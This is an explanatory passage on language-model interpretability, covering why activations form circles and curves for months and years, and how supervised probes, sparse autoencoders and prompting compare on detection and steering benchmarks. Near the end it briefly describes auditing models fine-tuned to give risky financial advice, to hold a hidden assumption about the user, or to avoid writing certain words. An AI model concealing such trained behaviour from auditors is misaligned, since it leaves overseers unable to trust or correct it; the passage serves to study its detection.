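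The scores of rival shapes were often so close that Tiblias and colleagues needed 500 resamplings of the data to pick the best one. Shuffled labels gave much worse scores than real ones, which rules out a fit to noise but doesn't help to choose between shapes. Tiblias and colleagues suggest that models may hold several valid representations at once. It's also possible that one curve fits several hypotheses. If the curve bends through enough dimensions, one linear map can flatten it into a circle, another can stretch it into a line, and a third can gather it into clusters. Modell, Rubin-Delanchy and Whiteley (2025), in *The Origins of Representation Manifolds in Large Language Models*, argue that this helps the model because later layers can then compute more functions of the value with linear operations alone.

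The evidence that models use these shapes is weaker here. Adding noise to the subspace at the date's token made Llama-3.2-3B less accurate, while the same noise in random subspaces of fewer than 100 dimensions had no detectable effect. This shows that the subspace holds the date, but not that the model uses the shape, because noise would destroy the date whatever its shape. Accuracy correlated with how well the shapes fitted (at about 0.5), but only among the Llama models. The Qwen and Gemma models did no better than chance on these questions, yet their activations formed the same kinds of shape. For the question about seasons, Qwen's clusters fitted better than those of a Llama model with 70 billion parameters.

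### Why text produces circles

A clear shape in a model that can't do the task needs an explanation other than usefulness. Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, derive the circle of months from how often words occur near each other. Let Pᵢⱼ be the probability that words i and j occur together and Pᵢ the probability of word i. The quantity

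Mᵢⱼ ≈ log(Pᵢⱼ / (PᵢPⱼ))

is zero for unrelated words and positive for words that attract each other. Simple word embeddings, which give each word one fixed vector, learn vectors whose dot products reproduce M.

Suppose that for two months, M depends only on the interval between them, so that Mᵢⱼ = C(i − j), counted around the year, with C(m) = C(−m). Each row of the table is then the row above it, shifted by one place. Multiply this table by a wave that completes k cycles a year. Writing m for i − j gives

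Σⱼ C(i − j) cos(2πkj/12) = λₖ cos(2πki/12)

λₖ = Σₘ C(m) cos(2πkm/12)

because the sine terms for m and −m cancel. The table only rescales the wave, and the matching sine wave has the same λₖ. Vectors with the right dot products therefore give month i the coordinates

√(λₖ/6) · (cos(2πki/12), sin(2πki/12))

for each k from 1 to 5, plus two smaller pieces for k = 0 and k = 6. For k = 1, this pair of coordinates is the calendar on a circle.

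If C is 1 for a month with itself and halves with each month of distance, λ₁ to λ₅ are 1.98, 0.98, 0.61, 0.42 and 0.36. PCA returns the calendar circle first, but the circle accounts for only 44% of the variance between months. The faster waves bend the circle into further dimensions. Modell and colleagues saw such bends in Mistral 7B, where the rings of weekdays and months rise and fall along the third principal component. A sequence of years doesn't return to its start, so the same argument gives an open curve.

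Embeddings trained on Wikipedia matched these predictions well, except for kinks in the curve of years around the two world wars, which Wikipedia covers at unusual length. The activations of Gemma-2-2B had similar shapes. Word embeddings have these shapes even though they can't do calendar arithmetic, so it is unsurprising that GPT-2 has circles for weekdays and months but fails at questions about them.

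The circle doesn't require months to occur near each other. Karkada and colleagues set every entry of M between two months to zero, as if months were unrelated, and recomputed the embeddings with 1,000 dimensions. The months still formed a circle in the right order (they left out May, which is also a verb). Words such as "ski" and "beach" occur more in some seasons than in others, so a month's place in the year can be recovered from its links to them. Ten strongly seasonal words were enough to restore the order, but the number words from "one" to "seventeen" were not.

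The proof covers only word embeddings, and the only evidence that it extends to language models is that their activations form similar shapes. Word embeddings are also fixed, so they can't explain the effect of context. For example, when a prompt makes clear that "May" is a month, the circle of months in Gemma's activations becomes rounder from layer to layer.

Line lengths need another explanation, since a character count isn't a word in the text, but the mathematics is similar. Gurnee and colleagues suppose that each count should have a representation similar only to those of its neighbours. That would be easy in 150 dimensions, but with only six, the best approximation keeps the strongest waves and drops the rest. This leaves ripples, so the similarity between two counts falls below zero as they move apart and then rises above it again. The similarities measured in Claude follow the same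 pattern.

### Distance along a curve

If a curve represents a quantity, we might expect distances along it to match distances in the quantity. Modell and colleagues prove that they do under a mild condition. Let each value z have a unit vector φ(z), and suppose that for nearby values the cosine similarity is some smooth, decreasing function g of their squared distance d². For unit vectors,

‖φ(z) − φ(z′)‖² = 2 − 2g(d²) ≈ −2g′(0) · d²

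when d is small, because g(0) = 1. Each short step along the curve is therefore √(−2g′(0)) times as long as the step in the quantity. Adding up short steps gives the same ratio for whole paths, even where the cosine similarity of distant values has stopped being informative.

If years are represented by unit vectors and neighbouring years have a cosine similarity of 0.98, for example, each step is √0.04 = 0.2 long and the curve through a century has a length of 20. But two unit vectors are never more than 2 apart, so the curve has to wind back and forth to fit.

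Modell and colleagues tested the prediction on the years of the 20th century in GPT-2, using a group of SAE directions found by Engels and colleagues. The years lay in almost perfect order along the curve, but the distances between them didn't match the number of years, because recent years were farther apart. Measuring time by log(2019 − year) instead gave a correlation of 0.99. On this scale, the step from 1998 to 1999 is nearly six times as long as the step from 1900 to 1901. A model trained on web text could plausibly separate recent years more finely, but Modell and colleagues chose this scale after the simpler one didn't fit, so it needs a test on another model. For dates in a commercial embedding model from OpenAI, the ordinary yearly cycle gave a correlation of 0.97, while the fit for colours was weaker.

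These tests estimate distance along the curve by linking each point to its nearest neighbours, and one false link across a bend can ruin the estimate. Modell and colleagues often had to remove such links by hand. Researchers must also start with a proposed distance, which is easy to write down for years but not for emotions.

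## Searches with and without labels on the same tasks

Researchers found the number helix by averaging over known values, and the ring of weekdays in a dictionary trained without labels. The studies used different texts and measures, so comparing them doesn't show how much the labels contributed. Three benchmarks test both kinds of search on the same concepts and models and score them the same way. Even in these benchmarks, the methods called unsupervised usually had some help from labels, and the amount of help explains a good part of the results.

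### AxBench

Wu and colleagues took the 500 concepts in AxBench from automatically written descriptions of SAE features, such as biographical information about a person or the word "root" in mathematics. For each concept, GPT-4o-mini wrote the positive texts by answering ordinary instructions while working the concept into its answers. The negative texts are mostly Gemma's own answers to other instructions. Each method can learn from 72 positive and 72 negative texts, and the test uses about 36 new ones of each kind. Some test negatives are deliberately hard. For a concept about rivers, such a text might mention a bank that lends money.

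Methods that read activations score each token, and a text's score is its highest token score. Detection scores again run from 0.5 for guessing to 1 for perfect separation. Rumbelow ran Exemplar Partitioning on the same task at layer 20 of Gemma-2-2B and compared its scores with the published ones for that layer.

| Method | Use of the labelled texts | Detection score |
|---|---|---|
| ReFT-r1 | Fitting a direction | 0.965 |
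| Difference in means | Fitting a direction | 0.946 |
| Linear probe | Fitting a direction | 0.946 |
| Exemplar Partitioning | Choosing one of 5,796 regions | 0.937 |
| Word counts | Fitting a weight for each word | 0.931 |
| Asking a language model | None | 0.921 |
| SAE, feature chosen with labels | Choosing one of 16,384 features | 0.911 |
| SAE, pre-paired feature | None | 0.755 |
| PCA | Finding the main direction among positive texts | 0.712 |

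ReFT-r1, which Wu and colleagues introduced with the benchmark, trains one direction both to detect the concept and, when added to the activations, to make the model more likely to write the positive texts.

Each concept in AxBench comes from the description of the SAE feature it is paired with. This should favour the SAE, because every concept has a matching description in the dictionary. Poor descriptions probably explain part of the SAE's low score, since Wu and colleagues acknowledge that the descriptions tend to focus on single tokens and miss more abstract properties. AxBench can't measure how often a dictionary would lack a concept that a researcher chose independently.

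Rumbelow describes Exemplar Partitioning as the best unsupervised method on this task. It built its regions without labels but needed labels to choose one region per concept. That choice uses fairly little information, since picking one of 5,796 regions takes at most log₂ 5,796 ≈ 12.5 bits, while a difference in means uses labels to set 2,304 numbers. Choosing with labels also can't make a useless dictionary score well on new texts. If all 16,384 SAE features were unrelated to a concept, the best one would score about 0.69 by chance on the 144 texts used for choosing, but only about 0.5 on new texts. The score of 0.937 is therefore good evidence that the partition already contained useful detectors for most of the concepts.

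Rumbelow's detectors, though, scored each token by its cosine similarity to a region's mean, which treats the region as a direction instead of using the region itself. Using the exemplar in place of the mean lowered the score to 0.832. The 0.937 was also the highest score among ten variants. The other four variants that used means scored between 0.889 and 0.930, and the lowest-scoring of these had only 226 regions. Many of the 500 concepts must have shared a detector in that variant, so the test can't require very fine distinctions.

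Word counts scored 0.931 without using the model's activations, only 0.006 less than Exemplar Partitioning. Wu and colleagues attribute this to regularities in machine-written text. Much of the task evidently consists of recognising vocabulary, which clusters of activations capture well, so a high score doesn't show that a method could find something subtler, such as whether a statement is true. GPT-4o-mini also wrote the positive texts, while Gemma wrote most of the negative ones. A detector could therefore learn to tell the two models apart, although this would lower its score on the hard negatives, which GPT-4o-mini wrote.

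PCA did badly because subtracting the mean of the positive texts removes whatever they all share, leaving mostly how they differ from one another. This problem has little to do with dimension. Difference in means keeps what the positive texts share.

Positive texts are much rarer in practice than in a balanced test. Wu and colleagues added 3,600 negative texts, so that only about 1% were positive, and the ranking of the methods hardly changed.

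### A good detector can be a poor steering direction

The order changed much more when Wu and colleagues used the same directions for steering. A language model rated each answer from 0 to 2 on whether it included the concept, followed the instruction and was fluent, and the score was the harmonic mean of the three ratings. Across four layers in two Gemma models, the average score was 0.894 for prompting, 0.543 for ReFT-r1, 0.239 for difference in means, 0.165 for pre-paired SAE features and 0.098 for linear probes. The probes scored below the SAE features at steering even though they were among the best methods for detection.

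This fits the earlier distinction between the direction that represents a feature and the direction used to read it. A probe only has to separate two sets of texts, and moving an activation along the direction that best separates them may not produce the concept. Labels therefore help most with the task the direction was trained for.

Jørgensen and Hansen got better steering from SAEs by starting with the features instead of the concepts. They collected posts from 11 Stack Exchange forums, where users tag their own posts, and looked for SAE features in Gemma-2-9B that were active on a large share of the tokens in posts with a given tag, keeping only the best matches. For several forums, these features steered about as well as LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that takes relatively little compute, but not as well as prompting.

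AxBench chooses its concepts in advance, while this procedure drops any concept the dictionary doesn't capture well. The result shows that the dictionary contains good steering directions, but not that it has one for every concept a user might request. Prompting also did better with the forum tags than with AxBench's descriptions, possibly because the tags are simpler.

### Probes under difficult conditions

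With plenty of labelled texts, a probe can find a good direction without SAE features. SAE features might still help when labels are scarce or unreliable. If a property depends on a few features, a probe restricted to those features has far fewer weights to fit than one that uses thousands of coordinates.

Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, tested this idea on 113 sets of texts with yes/no labels. The tasks included recognising front-page headlines, the names of basketball players, and pairs of sentences in which one follows from the other. They used the last token's activation at layer 20 of Gemma-2-9B and repeated the main tests on Llama-3.1-8B. For each task, they ranked SAE features by

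|mean value on positive texts − mean value on negative texts|

and trained a logistic regression on the top 16 or 128. The rivals used the raw activations and included logistic regression, nearest neighbours and a small neural network. Both sides had labels, so the question was whether features found without labels make a better starting point.

The study varied the training conditions in four ways:

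- **Scarce data:** between 2 and 1,024 training texts.
- **Imbalance:** between 5% and 95% positive texts.
- **Wrong labels:** up to half of the training labels flipped at random.
- **Changed texts:** test texts that differed from the training texts, for example because they were in another language.

Someone who tries dozens of SAEs and reports the best test score will sometimes beat the baseline by luck. To prevent this, Kantamneni and colleagues simulated a user who picks the best method on validation data and only then runs it on the test data. They compared the user's scores with and without SAE probes among the options.

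With ample, balanced data, the first user chose an SAE probe for 14 of the 113 tasks and did slightly worse on average. With scarce or imbalanced data, access to SAE probes made no meaningful difference at any setting. Validation data would have been misleading when labels were wrong or texts were changed, so Kantamneni and colleagues compared an SAE probe directly with logistic regression. The SAE probe did worse on average in both cases.

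An SAE computes its features from the activation, so they can't contain information that the activation lacks. They also lose some information, because the SAE doesn't reconstruct the activation perfectly. The features can help detect a property only if they match it better than the raw coordinates do, and sometimes a feature matches less well than it seems to. In a task to detect the phrase "living room", a single SAE feature scored 0.99 on English texts but 0.64 on French translations, because it wasn't active on the French phrase at all.

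Earlier work at Anthropic reported a slight advantage for SAE probes on one dataset. Kantamneni and colleagues found that this advantage may have come from how many tokens each probe could use. When all probes used only the last token, SAE probes won on 2.2% of tasks. When SAE probes could use each feature's highest value anywhere in the text, they won on 19.6% of tasks against other probes that used only the last token. This fell to 8.7% when the other probes could also combine tokens.

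SAE features helped to expose flaws in two of the tasks. In a well-known collection of sentences labelled as grammatical or not, a panel of three language models disagreed with about a quarter of the labels. One SAE feature did much better than logistic regression on the sentences that the panel considered mislabelled, presumably because the feature was not trained on the wrong labels. In another task, telling human writing from ChatGPT's, the best feature was active mainly on punctuation. ChatGPT's texts more often ended in a full stop, and the human ones in a space. Kantamneni and colleagues first noticed both flaws in the SAE features, but could also find them with ordinary probes.

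### Concepts with many values

AxBench and the probing study test whether a concept is present. *MAxBench*, from September 2026, compares ten methods on four models with between 1 and 27 billion parameters. It uses six concepts that have many members or values: animals, countries, vehicles, plants, days and years. GPT-5 wrote sentences that end in a member of the concept, such as "Egypt", and the methods used the activations just before that word.

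Most of the methods describe a concept as a set of points

b + Lq

where b is an offset, the columns of L are up to 16 directions, and q can be any list of coefficients. For the methods trained on these sentences, b is the mean of the concept's activations. Suppose animals lie near (10, 0) and differ from one another only in the second coordinate. The direction (0, 1) describes how they differ, but without an offset it leads to points such as (0, 1), which is 10 units from any animal. Adding the offset gives (10, 1).

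To score a method, *MAxBench* draws random points from the set and moves the model's activation part of the way towards each one while the model answers ordinary instructions. A language model gives the answers the three ratings used in AxBench. A fourth rating, for diversity, penalises a method that keeps producing the same animal. The table gives the harmonic mean of the four ratings, averaged over the concepts, with a maximum of 2.

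| Method | Use of labels | Gemma-3-1B | Qwen-3.5-4B | Llama-3.1-8B | Gemma-3-27B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | None | 0.98 | 1.61 | 1.71 | 1.75 |
| Differences between members' means, with offset | Fitting | 1.59 | 1.26 | 1.22 | 1.45 |
| Factor analysis, with offset | None | 1.58 | 1.25 | 1.23 | 1.45 |
| PCA, with offset | None | 1.58 | 1.24 | 1.18 | 1.44 |
| Mixture of factor analyzers | Choosing a region | 1.40 | 1.30 | 0.84 | 0.92 |
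| SAE features, no offset | Choosing features | 0.99 | 0.89 | 1.12 | 1.25 |
| One difference in means, no offset | Fitting | 1.04 | 0.74 | 1.10 | 1.14 |
| Random points around the mean | None | 1.39 | 0.31 | 0.32 | 0.63 |

Labels for the individual members made almost no difference. PCA and factor analysis, which didn't use them, did about as well as the differences between members' means. But somebody had already selected sentences about animals, and that selection provided most of the information that labels provide elsewhere. PCA looks much better here than in AxBench mainly because it keeps the mean of those sentences as an offset.

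In all four models, a method with an offset beat the same method without one. In the smallest model, random points around the mean did nearly as well as the best methods, so the location of the concept mattered more than the directions around it. Random points failed in the three larger models, where good directions mattered too. The SAE features and the single directions had no offset, which probably explains part of their low scores.

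No method consistently beat prompting. Most did on Gemma-3-1B, because the model often failed to include the concept when asked, but prompting had the highest average score on the other three models. The method that came closest used a smooth curve through the averages for the days of the week. It scored 1.93 to prompting's 1.87 on Gemma-3-27B, but scored lower than prompting on Llama and Qwen.

The one advantage of the methods trained on general text was that they sometimes produced more members that weren't in the sample sentences. On Gemma-3-1B, the mixture of factor analyzers led to 65 mentions of new countries, compared with 26 to 36 for the methods that fitted a subspace to the sentences. On Gemma-3-27B, SAE features led to 57 mentions of new animals, compared with 29 to 35. But the mixture's results were erratic, and it produced only two new vehicles on Gemma-3-27B. Its chosen region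 may cover the wrong part of some concepts.

### What labels add

Labels help partly because they average out irrelevant variation. Take n texts with a concept and n without it, and suppose that some other feature varies with standard deviation s, independently of the concept. In the difference in means, this feature leaves a random remainder of typical size

s · √(2/n)

which is s/6 for the 72 texts of each kind in AxBench. In the earlier example of two clusters in 4,096 dimensions, the centres were 10 apart. If we add an unrelated yes/no feature with a gap of 20, its standard deviation is 10, so PCA and k-means both split on it first. In the difference in means it contributes only about 1.7, against 10 for the feature we want.

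But the small noise in the other coordinates adds up. Each coordinate contributes about 1/6, and together they make a vector of length √4,096 / 6 ≈ 10.7, so the fitted direction has a cosine similarity of only about 0.68 with the right one. Even so, the averages of the two clusters are about 4.5 standard deviations apart along the fitted direction, so it classifies new points very well.

Averaging removes only variation that is unrelated to the labels. The full stops in ChatGPT's texts remained after averaging because they were correlated with the label, and more texts from the same source would have made them stand out more. Hard negatives and contrast pairs address this problem.

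Labels also specify which of many valid splits the researcher wants, since nothing in the activations marks the one that matters for a particular question. When searches for truth without labels found an irrelevant word or a political leaning instead, a better clustering algorithm would not have helped, because it would still have had no basis for choosing the right split.

A few labels can be enough to choose a feature from a dictionary. If the candidate features are independent and each is present in half the texts, one labelled text rules out about half of them. Fourteen correct labels would then be enough to single out one of 16,384 features. Real features are rarer and overlap, so more labels are needed, but this helps to explain why using 144 labelled texts to choose a feature from a dictionary worked almost as well as fitting a new direction.

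### Looking for concepts nobody has named

Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, argue that detection and steering benchmarks test SAEs on the wrong tasks. These tasks start from a named concept, and there are many good methods for that. SAEs are more useful, they argue, when the goal is to find the concept, as when a newspaper wants to know what makes people click on a headline. The concept can be a familiar one like surprise, since an editor may still not know that it predicts clicks.

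Their main evidence is Movva and colleagues' method for generating hypotheses. It trains an SAE on text embeddings, selects the features that best predict an outcome such as clicks, and has a language model describe them. It produced more statistically significant hypotheses than topic models, counting phrases or prompting a language model, and human raters found them more helpful. The method does use labels, such as the number of clicks each headline got, but nobody had to name the concepts.

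In a second example, Lindsey and colleagues used a relative of the SAE to study how a language model writes a rhyming couplet. The first line ended in "grab it". Before the model began the second line, features for words that rhyme with "it" and for "rabbit" were active, and the line ended in "rabbit". Interventions confirmed that the model had planned the rhyme. To find this with a probe, a researcher would have had to suspect in advance that the model plans its rhymes.

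Peng and colleagues add that errors matter less in discovery. A feature that misses half the headlines about protests makes a poor detector, but it can still lead researchers to suspect that protests affect clicks. They can then label the headlines directly and test the idea without the SAE. The argument is reasonable, but it applies to any source of hypotheses, so SAEs still have to outperform the alternatives. Peng and colleagues also acknowledge that some researchers consider tasks with known concepts, such as steering, more important.

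Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2026), in *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing*, compared two ways of finding unknown differences between versions of a model. Both versions answered 1,000 prompts from real users. In one method, a language model listed the differences between each pair of answers, and an algorithm clustered these differences into general hypotheses. The other method ran the answers through a separate model with an SAE and identified features that were active more often on one version's answers. A language model then checked the hypotheses on 500 new prompts.

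The two methods were about equally accurate. Both detected harmful advice from a version of Qwen trained on risky financial advice, but only the method without an SAE detected that its answers had shrunk from about 496 tokens to 68. In a comparison of two releases of Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, the method without an SAE found that the newer release used more tables, while the SAE method found more vertical bars and hyphens, which are used to format tables. Both were right, since the share of answers with tables had risen from 0.7% to 13.9%, but the first description is easier to use. The SAE method described an increase in mathematical notation more explicitly.

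*Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) had reported a clearer advantage for SAEs. Hypotheses from SAEs held up more often than those from language models when the paper compared many models at once, and about equally often in its other comparisons. The results don't conflict, because Kempf and colleagues compared only two models at a time and used an improved version of the method without an SAE. SAEs may have an advantage only when there are too many texts for a language model to summarise without losing detail.

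Both studies used the SAE to analyse finished answers rather than the activations of the models being compared, so they are weak evidence about what a search inside a model could find. In one test, Kempf and colleagues used a version of Gemma trained to assume that its user was a woman. Neither method found the assumption, because the model never stated it in those answers. Kempf and colleagues think that access to the model's activations could plausibly have revealed it. Rumbelow's search for hidden words is encouraging on this point, since the new regions often revealed a word that the model avoided writing. But those models were giving clues to the word, so a language model given only the clues might also have guessed many of the words.
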